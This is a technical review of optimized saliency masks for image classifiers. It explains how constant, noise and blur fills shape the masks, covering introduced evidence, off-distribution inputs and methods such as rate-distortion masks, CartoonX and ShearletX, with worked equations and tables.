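# Blur, noise and constant fills in optimized saliency masks, and the problem of unnatural inputs

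## How a mask is optimized and why masked pixels need a replacement

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes an image and returns a number, called a class score, for each category on a fixed list. Many classifiers end with softmax, a function that turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Classifiers are usually trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs from the web. Its most common version has 1,000 categories and about 1.28 million training images, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023).

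A classifier can label images correctly while relying on the wrong features. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, imagine a dataset in which polar bears are the only class that appears with snow. A classifier could then label every polar bear correctly by detecting the snow instead of the bear. A saliency map is meant to expose such errors by giving each pixel a number for how much it matters to the score of a chosen class.

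One early way to make such a map was to take the gradient, which measures how much the score would change if each pixel changed by a tiny amount. In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) point out that this fails even for a linear classifier, $f(x) = \langle w, x\rangle + b$. Its gradient is $w$ for every image, so a photograph of a robin gets the same explanation as a photograph of a truck. They instead deleted whole regions of the image, measured the score, and used an optimizer to search for the region that matters most.

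The optimizer outputs a mask $m$, which assigns each pixel a value from 0 to 1. A value of 1 keeps the pixel, 0 replaces it fully, and values in between replace it partly. The fill is whatever replaces the masked pixels. The perturbation operator $\Phi(x_0; m)$ is the rule that combines an image $x_0$, the mask and the fill into an edited image.

### The two objectives

Fong and Vedaldi describe two "games". In the deletion game, the aim is to find the smallest region whose replacement makes the class score collapse:

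$$m^* = \arg\min_{m} \; \lambda \lVert 1 - m \rVert_1 + f_c(\Phi(x_0; m))$$

Here $f_c$ is the score of class $c$. The second term is the score of the edited image, which the optimization is meant to lower. The first term adds up $1 - m$ over all pixels, so it measures how much of the image the mask replaces, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty per pixel. Without this penalty, replacing the entire image would be a trivial solution, since that is enough to destroy the score.

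The preservation game turns both terms around. It looks for the smallest region that keeps the score high when everything else gives way to the fill:

$$m^* = \arg\min_{m} \; \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1 - f_c(\Phi(x_0; m))$$

Now the price falls on the pixels that stay, and the minus sign rewards a high score.

The two games often pick out different pixels. Dabkowski and Gal, who worked in parallel, call the two regions the "smallest destroying region" and the "smallest sufficient region". In their photograph of seals, the sufficient region is a scrap of face with whiskers, so small that a person would struggle to name the animal, but the classifier still gives "seal" more than 90%. The destroying region is much larger because it has to cover all the evidence for seals in the picture.

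Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, saw more artifacts in masks from the deletion objective than in masks from the preservation objective. They suspect that deletion is easier because, on ImageNet, a mask can succeed by raising the score of any of the 999 other classes, whereas preservation has to keep the score of one specific class high. The choice of score also contributes. Fong and Vedaldi minimize a softmax probability, which can fall because another class's score has risen, even if the evidence for the original class is still visible.

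An optimized mask can show that a classifier relies on an unexpected part of an image. For a photograph that the classifier labelled "chocolate sauce", Fong and Vedaldi obtained a mask over the spoon instead of the jar full of sauce. They then blurred each object by hand, and blurring the spoon lowered the score more than blurring the jar. Their tentative explanation is that ImageNet's chocolate-sauce pictures contain more spoons than jars.

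### One round of the optimization

Trying out every mask is hopeless. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 of them, and so $2^{50176}$ masks even if each pixel can only stay or go. Fractional mask values get around this, because they make the objective differentiable, and the optimizer can then improve a mask a little at a time. Fong and Vedaldi start from a centred circle, the smallest one that suppresses 99% of the score when compared with a fully blurred image. Each round after that goes as follows, in the outline that Chang and colleagues give of the 2017 method:

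1. Build the edited image. For most fills this is a blend, $e(u) = m(u)\,x_0(u) + (1 - m(u))\,r(u)$, where $u$ is a pixel and $r$ is the fill.
2. Run the classifier on $e$, read off the class score and add the penalty.
3. Compute the gradient of that total with respect to the mask. The classifier's own weights stay fixed throughout.
4. Move each mask value a small step against its gradient, and clip the result so that it stays between 0 and 1.

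Fong and Vedaldi run 300 such rounds with Adam, a version of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each variable.

Step 3 deserves a closer look, because the fill is inside it. For the deletion objective and a single colour channel, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial m(u)} = -\lambda + \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial e(u)}\,\bigl(x_0(u) - r(u)\bigr)$$

where $L$ is the total from step 2. The $-\lambda$ nudges every pixel back towards "keep". The other part pulls a pixel towards "replace" if bringing back more of the original there would raise the score. That pull is proportional to the difference between the original pixel and the fill. If the two happen to match, the pull is zero, and the pixel drifts back to "keep" however much the classifier depends on it. Mucsányi and colleagues describe the same trouble in integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients on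 the way from a reference image to the real one: with a black reference, the black pixels of a black camera get no credit for the class "camera". So the fill steers the search from the first step on, well before anyone looks at the finished mask.

Run exactly as above, the procedure tends to go wrong. Neural networks react in nonsensical ways to certain fine patterns, and a search with one free number per pixel is very good at finding such patterns. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the unrestrained mask draws structured swirls along the rim of a cup, and the classifier no longer recognizes the cup. Their working version of the deletion objective therefore has more parts:

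$$\min_{m} \; \lambda_1 \lVert 1 - m \rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \sum_u \lVert \nabla m(u) \rVert_\beta^\beta + \mathbb{E}_\tau\bigl[ f_c(\Phi(x_0(\cdot - \tau); M)) \bigr]$$

The size penalty, with weight $\lambda_1$, is the one described earlier, which grows with the number of replaced pixels. The total-variation penalty, with weight $\lambda_2$, grows with the differences between neighbouring mask values, so it is lower for a smooth blob than for speckle. The method optimizes a mask of 28 by 28 values, then enlarges it eightfold and softens it into the full-size mask $M$, so $M$ cannot contain very fine detail. The jitter $\tau$ randomly shifts the image and mask relative to each other by a few pixels, which disrupts any effect that depends on exact alignment.

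In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) object that these additions combine a score, an area and a degree of smoothness, which have no common scale. Different weights give different masks, and there is no clear way to say which is better. They instead fix the area in advance (for example, at 5% of the image, then 10%, then 20%) and search only among sufficiently smooth masks for the one with the highest score at each area. The mask with the smallest area that reaches a chosen score then serves as the explanation.

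This simplifies the trade-off but does not change the fill. In one of their examples, a photograph of a porcupine, keeping about 15% of the image and blurring the rest gives a higher score than the untouched photograph. The original surroundings may have lowered the score for "porcupine", or the blurred surroundings may raise it, and the score curve alone cannot show which.

*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) introduces a more recent method of this family, which optimizes a soft mask to preserve either a frozen vision model's class probabilities or its internal representation of the image. This method also has to replace the unselected pixels, so it makes two replacement images from the original.

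### Why pixels cannot simply be left out

Masked pixels need replacement values because a convolutional network, the type of classifier in most of this work, cannot skip part of an image. It slides small filters across the image, and at each position it multiplies the pixel values under the filter by fixed weights and adds up the products, so every pixel must have a value. As Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) put it in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, one cannot leave a "hole" that the model should ignore. With text, leaving a part out is more or less possible, since a sentence minus a word is still a sequence of words.

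Writing a zero into the hole does not help, because zero is a colour like any other. In a raw image it is black. Standard practice is to subtract the average of the training images before an image enters the network, and after that step, as Mucsányi and colleagues note, a zero usually stands for a medium grey. (Vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and process them as a set, can drop patches outright. They are the main exception.)

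*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives the general form of the problem. A trained model is a function of a complete input. Predicting from only some of the features requires a different function, $F(x, S)$, whose output does not change when anything outside the subset $S$ changes. The classifier does not come with this function, so it has to be constructed by convention. The 26 explanation methods that the paper collects use many conventions, including zeros, default values, blur, samples from a generative model, and separate models trained on fewer features. Covert and colleagues trace the reasoning these methods share to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which tests whether a factor matters by comparing a case that has it with an otherwise identical case that lacks it.

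A factor can't simply be removed from an image, because something always fills its place. A mask therefore shows the smallest region that, if replaced with a particular fill, would make the score collapse. Chang and colleagues treat saliency as this kind of counterfactual question, which changes with the choice of fill.

Jain and colleagues give the example of a dog in its owner's arms, where the question is how much the classifier's score for the dog depends on the person. Painting the person grey gives the score for a dog next to a flat grey silhouette. Blurring the person gives the score for a dog held by a smear of skin and clothing colours. A generative model might replace the person with a sofa. Each score is a fact about the classifier, and there is no reason they should agree.

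A fill can also add information to an image. Dabkowski and Gal give the example of a constant green fill, which may count as evidence for grass and so raise the score of animals that often appear on grass, such as giraffes. They call this introduced evidence and say that every way of removing part of an image creates some. The outline of the mask can add evidence as well.

Fong and Vedaldi wanted to simulate a "naturalistic or plausible imaging effect", the kind of change that could have happened to a real photograph. They had no access to the process that generates images, so they settled for three "obvious proxies": a constant colour, random noise and Gaussian blur. Five years later, Jain and colleagues could still find no clear justification for regarding any of the usual fills as a good stand-in for missing content. *On Thin Ice* (2025), which tests detectors for wildlife monitoring,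 still uses constant fill, blur and noise as representative of the most common ways to remove information.

### Images that training would never have supplied

A plausible image is one that fits the training distribution, the spread of images that the process behind the training data tends to produce. For ImageNet, that process is roughly people taking photographs and putting them on the web, and researchers collecting and labelling them. An off-distribution, or off-manifold, input is an image that this process would almost never produce. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) describes images with masked or blurred regions as "statistically different from natural examples in the dataset".

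A photograph of a dog on a beach may come out slightly smeared because the dog moved, but no camera takes one with a perfectly even grey disc where the dog's head should be. *Hide and Seek* (2026), a recent comparison of fills, makes the general point that a constant-colour fill resembles no region of a real photograph.

The definition of an unnatural input depends on its probability, not on whether it looks odd to a person. Fong and Vedaldi note that some of the inputs that cause strange behaviour in a network do not look unnatural at all. The boundary between natural and unnatural inputs is also not sharp, since photographs with black bars and pixelated faces do appear on the web.

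A classifier's good track record covers only images from its training distribution. Training fits the weights to photographs and does not determine the right score for a dog whose head is replaced by a grey disc. If the search for a mask runs through thousands of such images, it raises what Chang and colleagues call the "somewhat unusual question" of how the classifier responds outside its training distribution.

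This leaves two questions. The first is whether grey, noise and blur fills lead the optimizer to the same region of the same photograph, and if not, why. The second is what can be inferred from a score on an unnatural image, since the score may have dropped because the dog's head is gone or because the picture now contains a grey disc.

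## Constant colour and noise as replacements

A constant fill gives every fully masked pixel the same colour, while a noise fill gives each one its own random value. Both are blended with the original image $x$ to give the edited image $e = m\,x + (1-m)\,r$, where $m$ is the mask and $r$ is the fill. The gradient of the classifier's output with respect to a pixel's mask value, called the blend gradient, is therefore the classifier's gradient at that pixel times $x - r$.

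In a colour image, one mask value usually controls all three channels, so its gradient through the blend is a sum over red, green and blue. These terms can cancel, which may leave the mask value with no gradient even where the pixel differs from the fill.

Fong and Vedaldi consider a black fill, which reduces the blend to multiplying the image by the mask. At the intact image, the gradient with respect to the mask is the classifier's gradient times the pixel value. For a linear classifier this is $w \odot x$, the weight times the pixel at each position, which at least varies with the image. Sagemüller and Verdier (2022), in *Ablation Path Saliency*, find the same kind of product for any fill. They optimize a sequence of masks leading from the photograph to the fill, and the gradient for each mask is the classifier's gradient times the difference between the photograph and the fill. If the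 sequence is a plain fade, the average of these products is the integrated-gradients map. With a black fill, the difference is zero at black pixels, which is why integrated gradients gives a black camera no credit and an optimized mask misses a black object.

### Pixels that match the fill

If a pixel already matches the fill, no mask value changes it, so more optimization steps or a better starting mask would not help. In the deletion game such a pixel returns to "keep", so a mask with a black fill cannot mark a black cat. In the preservation game the size penalty pushes the pixel towards "replace". The mask can then keep a rim of bright wall around the cat and replace the cat itself, while the image given to the classifier still contains the cat's complete silhouette.

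A classifier with three pixels is enough to show how much depends on the fill. Suppose its score is the sum of the pixel values, so the weights are (1, 1, 1), and the image is (0.9, 0.5, 0.1), where 0 is black and 1 is white. The score is 1.5. Each deleted pixel costs 0.2. The deletion objective then minimizes

$$L = \sum_i \bigl[m_i x_i + (1-m_i)\,r\bigr] + 0.2\sum_i (1-m_i) = 1.5 - \sum_i (1-m_i)\,(x_i - r - 0.2)$$

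Deleting a pixel pays off only if it is brighter than the fill by more than 0.2.

| Fill | $x_i - r$ for the three pixels | Deleted pixels | Score afterwards | Score plus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 1 and 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Mid-grey (0.5) | 0.4, 0, −0.4 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| White (1) | −0.1, −0.5, −0.9 | none | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The classifier is the same in every row and weighs all three pixels equally. White is the strongest evidence this classifier can get, so no replacement with white lowers the score. If the weights were all −1, dark pixels would be the evidence, and the mask would delete pixels 2 and 3 with the white fill and none with the black fill. No single colour is therefore neutral for every classifier. Fong and Vedaldi use an average colour, which avoids the largest contrasts, but the mask then misses pixels that already have that colour, like pixel 2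 under the grey fill.

If the classifier were linear, the preservation game with the same penalty per kept pixel would keep exactly the pixels that the deletion game removes, since the same condition selects the pixels in both. When the two games select different pixels in a real photograph under one fill and one penalty, as they do for Dabkowski and Gal's seals, the classifier's nonlinearity must contribute to the difference.

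Constant fills are still common. *Activation-Deactivation* (2025) and *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) both work with a set of pixels that is sufficient to preserve the classification when every other pixel is set to a predefined value. A set that is sufficient with one fill value may not be sufficient with another.

*SSplain* (2025) explains classifications of retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease of premature babies, from images that contain only the segmented blood vessels. It multiplies the image by an optimized mask, so the fill is zero, and it allows positive mask values only on vessel pixels. This restriction loses nothing, because the background is already zero and stays zero under any mask value. However, the explanation can only contain vessels, so if the classifier responded to an area where vessels are missing, the mask could not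 show it.

The same blind spot exists outside images. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (Frehr, Pelayo and colleagues, 2026) optimizes masks over a signal's frequency components, again with zero as the fill. Frehr and colleagues found that masks can assign relevance to regions with almost no signal energy, which they attribute mostly to irrelevant noise. The blend gradient suggests another reason. The mask value for a component near zero gets almost no gradient from the classifier, and this method's size penalty stops acting once the mask is within its budget, so a random starting value can survive. Frehr and colleagues add a penalty on mask values wherever the component's magnitude falls below a threshold, which the user has to tune to the data.

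### Evidence from the fill and from the mask's pattern

Under the white fill, replacing the dark third pixel would raise the score by 0.9. This is the simplest form of introduced evidence, where the fill itself supplies what the classifier responds to. The grass-like green fill of Dabkowski and Gal would have the same effect on a real classifier. In the preservation game, a mask for "giraffe" could get part of its score from the green area and so need to keep less of the giraffe. In the deletion game, a mask for some other animal could lower that animal's softmax probability just by raising the score for "giraffe".

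A harmless fill colour would not solve the problem, because the mask itself can draw. For a greyscale image, suppose that $t$ is any picture in which each pixel lies somewhere between the fill and the original. The mask

$$m(u) = \frac{t(u)-r(u)}{x(u)-r(u)}$$

turns the photograph into $t$ exactly (where the two already match, any mask value will do). With a black fill and a bright sky, that leaves nearly the whole range of greys to draw with. One mask value for three colour channels is more restrictive, but still leaves one free number per pixel.

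The pattern that a mask draws with a constant fill can be too faint to notice. Dabkowski and Gal show a photograph that the classifier confidently labels "tabby cat". Applying a mask with a zero fill barely changes the photograph visibly, but the classifier no longer detects the cat. A mask value of 0.98 darkens a pixel of brightness 0.9 by 0.018, which is less than 5 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The size penalty does little to prevent this, because a faint pattern at 0.98 over the whole image is penalized no more than fully replacing 2% of it.

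Intermediate mask values can cause trouble even when they form no elaborate pattern. Sagemüller and Verdier give the example of a person half-blended into a picture of a hallway, which looks to a human like a ghost rather than a person who is 50% present. A classifier may likewise assign the blend to a different class. They therefore nudge mask values below 0.5 towards 0 and values above 0.5 towards 1 between optimization steps.

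Dabkowski and Gal's remedy is to make the fill unpredictable. They train a second network to produce masks, using 250,000 ImageNet images for each classifier they explain, and generate a new fill for every edited image. Half the time the fill is a strongly blurred copy of the photograph, and otherwise it is a random colour with Gaussian noise that changes sharply from pixel to pixel. A pattern that misleads the classifier against a red background may then fail against a blue one. They report that this greatly improved the masks, but they claim only that the noisy colour alone makes a reliable artifact "slightly harder" to produce, and they still need a smoothness penalty.

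They also check masks in a way that needs no fill at all. They cut out the smallest rectangle that contains the whole salient region, resize it to the classifier's input size, and compute

$$s = \log\bigl(\max(a,\,0.05)\bigr) - \log p$$

where $a$ is the rectangle's share of the image and $p$ is the class probability for the crop. Lower is better. A crop of a quarter of the image with a probability of 0.9 gets about −1.3 with natural logarithms. This rules out patterns drawn by the mask, though it enlarges the object, ignores its proportions and brings back whatever background lies in the corners of the rectangle.

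### Why these fills produce artifacts more easily than blur

Fong and Vedaldi found that unrestrained deletion masks exploit artifacts particularly often with constant and noise fills. They attribute this to both fills creating sharp colour contrasts more easily than blur can. Their example for the constant fill is a photograph with a pole against the sky. The optimizer leaves the pole intact and adds sharp, unnatural shapes to the sky, after which GoogLeNet, the classifier in their experiments, no longer recognizes the image.

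The blend gradient makes this explanation plausible. A flat sky hardly changes when blurred, so a mask that blends in a blurred copy can draw almost nothing in that part of the image. A grey fill differs from blue sky everywhere. Noise also differs from it almost everywhere, and the difference varies from pixel to pixel.

The evidence that blur is less prone to artifacts is thin, though. Fong and Vedaldi illustrate the claim with two photographs, for which they used different step sizes and penalties. For one of them, the cup with swirls along its rim, they applied constant colour, noise and blur together, so the swirls came from a mix that included blur. The claim rests mainly on the argument about contrast and on their experience with the method.

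Smoothness penalties suppress artifacts from any fill, but they also distort the mask. In one of Sagemüller and Verdier's examples, strong smoothing pushes the mask for a dog into a corner of the image, with its peak misleadingly in front of the nose. They suspect this happens because most of the mask's slope then falls outside the frame, where the penalty does not count it. They also note that the amount of smoothing needed cannot be known in advance.

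### One noise sample or a fresh one at every step

Fong and Vedaldi define their noise fill as an independent Gaussian value for each pixel. It makes a large difference whether the method draws these values once or redraws them at every step.

If the method draws the noise only once, the noise is just another fixed picture, and the optimizer can fit the mask to its random values. For a photograph in which every pixel is 0.5 and a linear score with weight 1 for every pixel, noise with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2 leaves the score unchanged on average. But about 16% of the pixels get a noise value below 0.3, and deleting each of these lowers the score by more than the earlier deletion penalty of 0.2. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the optimized mask is then roughly 8,000 scattered dots that mark features of the noise sample, not of the photograph. With the same mask and new noise,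 the score no longer drops on average.

A coarse mask largely removes this problem. If one mask value applies to a block of 8 by 8 pixels, the noise in the block averages out to within about 0.025 of its mean, so a gap of 0.2 almost never occurs.

With fresh noise at every step, the optimizer in effect works with the average score over all possible samples. For a linear model, that average is easy to compute. If the noise $n$ has mean $\mu$, then

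$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\langle w,\; m \odot x + (1-m)\odot n\rangle + b\bigr] = \langle w,\; m \odot x + (1-m)\odot \mu\rangle + b$$

The right-hand side is the score with a constant fill of colour $\mu$. For a linear model, averaged noise is therefore equivalent to a flat colour and has the same blind spot. In the three-pixel example, a fill drawn uniformly from greys between 0 and 1 would delete only pixel 1, as mid-grey does. The same holds for Dabkowski and Gal's random colours.

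Real classifiers are curved, and there the spread of the noise matters too. Let $\bar e = m \odot x + (1-m)\odot\mu$ be the average edited image, and let $s$ be the standard deviation of independent noise. A second-order approximation gives

$$\mathbb{E}[f_c(e)] \approx f_c(\bar e) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_u (1-m(u))^2\, s^2\, \frac{\partial^2 f_c}{\partial e(u)^2}$$

The extra term can make a pixel visible even if it has exactly the average colour of the noise. Suppose the score for a single pixel is $1 - 10\,(e-0.5)^2$, which is highest at mid-grey, and the pixel's value is 0.5. A constant mid-grey fill leaves the score at 1. Noise with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2 lowers the average score to 0.6 when it fully replaces the pixel, and this drop of 0.4 easily outweighs a penalty of 0.2.

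The optimizer may still fail to find it. For small changes from the intact image, the score falls in proportion to $(1-m)^2$, while the penalty rises in proportion to $1-m$. The total therefore gets worse until the mask value drops to 0.75, and gradient descent starting from the intact image would never get past that point.

The spread of the noise also adds evidence to the image, in the form of faint edges. Many filters in a neural network respond to the difference between neighbouring pixels, and a rectifier then sets negative responses to zero. On a flat grey patch, such a filter outputs exactly 0. On noise with the same average colour and a standard deviation of 0.2, the difference between two neighbours is positive as often as negative, but the rectifier removes the negative values, so the average output is about 0.11.

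### Masks that minimize expected distortion

Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, build the average over noise into the definition of relevance. They borrow the idea from the theory of lossy compression, which asks how small a description can get (its rate) for a given amount of error (its distortion). A set of pixels is relevant if the classifier's score stays nearly constant when those pixels are fixed and all the others take random values. In the notation used here, with $n$ for the noise, the mask minimizes

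$$\mathbb{E}_n\Bigl[\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(f_c(x) - f_c(e)\bigr)^2\Bigr] + \lambda\lVert m\rVert_1, \qquad e = m\odot x + (1-m)\odot n$$

This resembles the preservation game, but the score should stay where it was instead of rising as high as possible. The expected distortion splits into two parts:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(f_c(x) - \mathbb{E}[f_c(e)]\bigr)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}[f_c(e)]$$

The first part penalizes any shift in the average score, including an increase. A mask like the one for the porcupine, where a small part of the image scores higher than the whole photograph, gets no reward for the excess. The second part penalizes variation in the score between noise samples. Suppose the original score is 0.8. A mask that gives 1.0 for half of the samples and 0.6 for the other half also averages 0.8, so a preservation game played on the average score would rate it as highly as a mask that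 gives 0.8 every time. But the varying mask has a distortion of 0.02, while the stable mask has a distortion of 0.

Finding the smallest such set is extremely hard. Macdonald and colleagues analyse a simplified version in which pixels are either 0 or 1 and the classifier answers yes or no. A set of pixels is relevant if keeping it fixed and filling the rest at random preserves the answer in at least a share $\delta$ of all fillings. For $\delta$ from one half up to but not including 1, deciding whether a relevant set of a given size exists is complete for the class $\mathrm{NP}^{\mathrm{PP}}$. Roughly, this means searching through sets and solving a hard counting problem to check each one. Approximating the smallest set is also hard. For an image with $d$ pixels, keeping all of them gives a set at most $d$ times too large. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a factor of $d^{1-\alpha}$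 for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. These are worst-case results about circuits built for the proof, and the problem may be easier for photographs. Still, gradient descent does not guarantee a mask close to the smallest.

In practice, Macdonald and colleagues let mask values vary between 0 and 1. They pass the mean and variance of the noisy image through the network layer by layer, treating the signals in each layer as Gaussian, so they don't need to draw samples. The noise has the mean and variance of the training images. In a second version, it also reproduces the 30 main patterns in how the pixels of those images vary together, so neighbouring pixels are no longer independent.

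They tested the method on handwritten digits from MNIST and colour photographs from STL-10. For a six, the mask marks an area at the top that distinguishes it from a zero or an eight. A six differs from them partly by a gap where they would have ink. A mask with a black fill could not mark that gap, because the background is already black, whereas noise sometimes puts ink there.

Macdonald and colleagues then started from random images and restored the original pixels in order of relevance, using 50 images each from MNIST and STL-10. Their ordering reduced the distortion fastest on MNIST. On STL-10 it was fastest at the beginning, but other methods did better once more of the image had been restored. This test approximates the same quantity that the method minimizes, so a good result is mostly evidence that the optimization works.

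Two 2021 papers extended the approach. *Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe* fixes the size of the mask and minimizes the distortion, which removes the need to choose $\lambda$, much as Fong and colleagues had done by fixing the area. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* revises the framework so that it can mask representations of the data other than pixels.

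### Wavelet and shearlet masks

The best-known use of that freedom is CartoonX, which Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers*, built on the wavelet transform. This transform rewrites an image as a sum of small wave-like patterns, each with its own position, size and orientation. The number that multiplies each pattern is its coefficient. A few coefficients for large patterns describe a smooth area, while a sharp edge takes many coefficients for small ones. CartoonX puts the mask on the coefficients instead of the pixels and fills the masked coefficients with noise:

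1. Start with a mask of ones on all coefficients.
2. Draw fresh Gaussian noise (64 samples in the main experiments), with the mean and standard deviation of the image's own coefficients at each scale.
3. Blend coefficients and noise according to the mask, and transform the result back into images.
4. Average the distortion of the classifier's output over these images and add the size penalty.
5. Adjust the mask by a gradient step and repeat, 2,000 times in all.

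CartoonX produces a simplified greyscale picture, smoothing away detail that the classifier did not need. In a photograph labelled "sports car", for example, it blurs the dogs and another vehicle. Another photograph, which the classifier mislabelled "diaper", shows a man holding a dog, but in the CartoonX picture he appears to be holding a baby. Kolek and colleagues suggest that the classifier may associate the man's pose with babies, and babies with diapers. They also show examples in which the picture offers no recognizable explanation.

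Kolek and colleagues compared the noise with a constant fill of zero for the wavelet coefficients and, judging by eye on examples, found that noise gave much more meaningful pictures. The gradient of the blend supports this judgement. Most wavelet coefficients of a photograph are close to zero, so a zero fill hardly changes them and their mask values receive almost no gradient from the classifier. Replacing such a coefficient with noise adds random detail to a smooth area, and the gradient can then reflect whether the classifier's output depends on that smoothness. They deliberately chose plain noise over a generative model, accepting that it does not represent natural images accurately.

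During optimization, CartoonX scores colour images with noise in the masked coefficients, but the picture it displays is greyscale and has zeros in those coefficients. For a linear classifier and noise with a mean of zero, replacing the noise with zeros would not change the average score. For a real network it can, because of the second-order term. Testing whether the picture alone keeps the classification therefore requires running the classifier on it.

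In *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022) do run that check in their follow-up method, ShearletX. It replaces wavelets with shearlets, elongated patterns in many orientations that describe edges more efficiently. It also penalizes brightness left in the final picture, because CartoonX tended to leave blurry areas that were hard to interpret. WaveletX is a version that keeps this penalty but uses ordinary wavelets.

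Their main argument for such masks is that they cannot create an edge where there was none. At an edge, the coefficients shrink only slowly as the patterns get finer, and multiplying them by mask values between 0 and 1 can make them shrink faster but never more slowly. Kolek and colleagues prove this for idealized images with unlimited resolution. The proof applies to the displayed picture, where the mask only reduces the coefficients, but not to the noise-filled images that the classifier receives during the search, where fresh noise can add edges anywhere.

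For real images, they measure the effect with what they call a hallucination score:

$$\mathrm{HS} = \frac{\text{edge pixels in the explanation that are not edge pixels in the image}}{\text{edge pixels in the image}}$$

They computed the score for 500 random ImageNet photographs and the classifier ResNet18. Pixel masks without smoothness constraints had extremely high scores. In one photograph of a barn, the mask created a second, artificial barn that was classified as "barn". The smooth masks of Fong and colleagues created almost no new edges. ShearletX and WaveletX created slightly more on average, but their highest scores were far below those of the unconstrained masks. The pattern was the same for other classifiers and mask sizes.

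The artificial barn also shows that fresh noise alone does not stop a mask from drawing. The optimization used 16 new noise samples at every step, which kept it from exploiting chance patterns in any one sample. But averaged noise acts much like a constant fill, and the mask can draw against a constant fill by keeping some pixels and dropping their neighbours. Preventing this requires a restriction on the mask, such as a smoothness penalty or a different representation.

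A second measure from the same experiment shows why a high class score is not enough to judge a mask. Kolek and colleagues divide the share of class probability that survives masking by the share of image information that the mask keeps. When information is measured as entropy, the unconstrained pixel masks scored highest. They preserved the class probability with very little of the image because the masking had added part of the evidence for the class. Kolek and colleagues disqualified them for their hallucination scores. ShearletX beat the smooth pixel masks on every version of the ratio, but it took about 54 seconds per image, compared with 12 for the smooth masks and 8 for WaveletX.

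Later papers use wavelets for different purposes. *RW-Net* (2025) applies CartoonX's objective to classifying 3D point clouds from a few examples. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) replaces ordinary image patches according to random masks, and uses wavelets only to describe how the patches' effects vary across the image.

The hallucination score counts only new edges. A green fill that suggests grass adds few edges inside the filled area, so the score would almost entirely miss it. The score also misses colour changes made by ShearletX, which can alter the colour of an area if the classifier did not need the original one. A low score is good evidence that the mask has not added a new object, but the mask may still have added colour that the classifier uses as evidence.

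## Gaussian blur and the choice of its width

A blurred copy of a photograph keeps roughly the right colours in the right places, so a mask can create less contrast by replacing parts of the image with blur than with a constant colour or noise. But the classifier can still use whatever information survives the blur, and may continue to recognize an object that the mask was meant to remove.

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The weights follow a bell curve whose standard deviation, σ, is the blur width. At σ = 10 pixels, about 86% of the weight comes from within 20 pixels of the centre.

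### Two operators called blur

Papers on optimized masks use the word "blur" for two different perturbation operators. Write $B_\sigma$ for the image blurred with width σ, and $\sigma_{\max}$ for the strongest blur allowed. One operator gives each pixel its own blur width, which depends on the mask:

$$e(u) = B_{\sigma_{\max}(1-m(u))}(u)$$

The other is the same blend as for constant colour and noise, with a single blurred copy $B_{\sigma_{\max}}$ as the fill.

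A variable-width kernel and a blend of the sharp and blurred images both leave the pixel sharp at $m = 1$ and blur it fully at $m = 0$. At intermediate values, the kernel's result resembles a slightly out-of-focus photograph, while the blend lays a faded sharp picture over a blurry one.

Dabkowski and Gal use the blend for their blurred fills. *Interpreting Undesirable Pixels for Image Classification on Black-Box Models* (Kang, Jung and Lee, 2019) also uses it, in a search for pixels whose blurring raises a class score. In one example, blurring a moustache raises the score for "abaya", a garment worn by Muslim women.

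Fong and Vedaldi print the variable-width version, but with the mask the wrong way round. Their formula is

$$[\Phi(x_0; m)](u) = \int g_{\sigma_0 m(u)}(v-u)\, x_0(v)\, dv$$

where $g$ is the Gaussian kernel and $\sigma_0$ is the maximum width. Here the blur grows with $m$, so a mask value of 1 blurs the pixel as strongly as possible. In the lines for constant colour and noise directly above, a value of 1 keeps the pixel. The deletion objective in the same paper also charges for $1 - m$, on the understanding that low values delete.

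Combining the printed blur formula with that objective would give a useless result, because a mask of all ones would blur the whole photograph without incurring any penalty. This is almost certainly a notation error, since the rest of the paper treats 1 as "keep". Fong and colleagues use the correct form in 2019, with a width of $\sigma_{\max}(1-m(u))$.

It is less clear which operator produced the 2017 masks. In *SAM*, a study of how sensitive explanation methods are to their settings, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) describe the 2017 method as blending the image with one blurred copy. They based their code on the code Fong and Vedaldi released, so the original experiments may well have used the blend too.

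### What a given width removes

The effect of blur is easiest to calculate for stripes. Take a pattern whose brightness varies as $\cos(2\pi u/P)$, where the period $P$ is the distance in pixels from one bright stripe to the next. Averaging a cosine with symmetric weights gives back the same cosine with less contrast:

$$B_\sigma(u) = e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/P^2}\cos(2\pi u/P)$$

The exponential is the fraction of contrast that survives. It falls to one half at a period of about 5.3σ, or 53 pixels for σ = 10. Blur therefore removes detail finer than a certain scale and lets coarser structure through. For σ = 10:

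| Period in pixels | Contrast left by full blur | Blend at $m = 0.5$ | Variable width at $m = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | under 0.1% | 50% | 0.7% |
| 20 | 0.7% | 50% | 29% |
| 50 | 45% | 73% | 82% |
| 100 | 82% | 91% | 95% |

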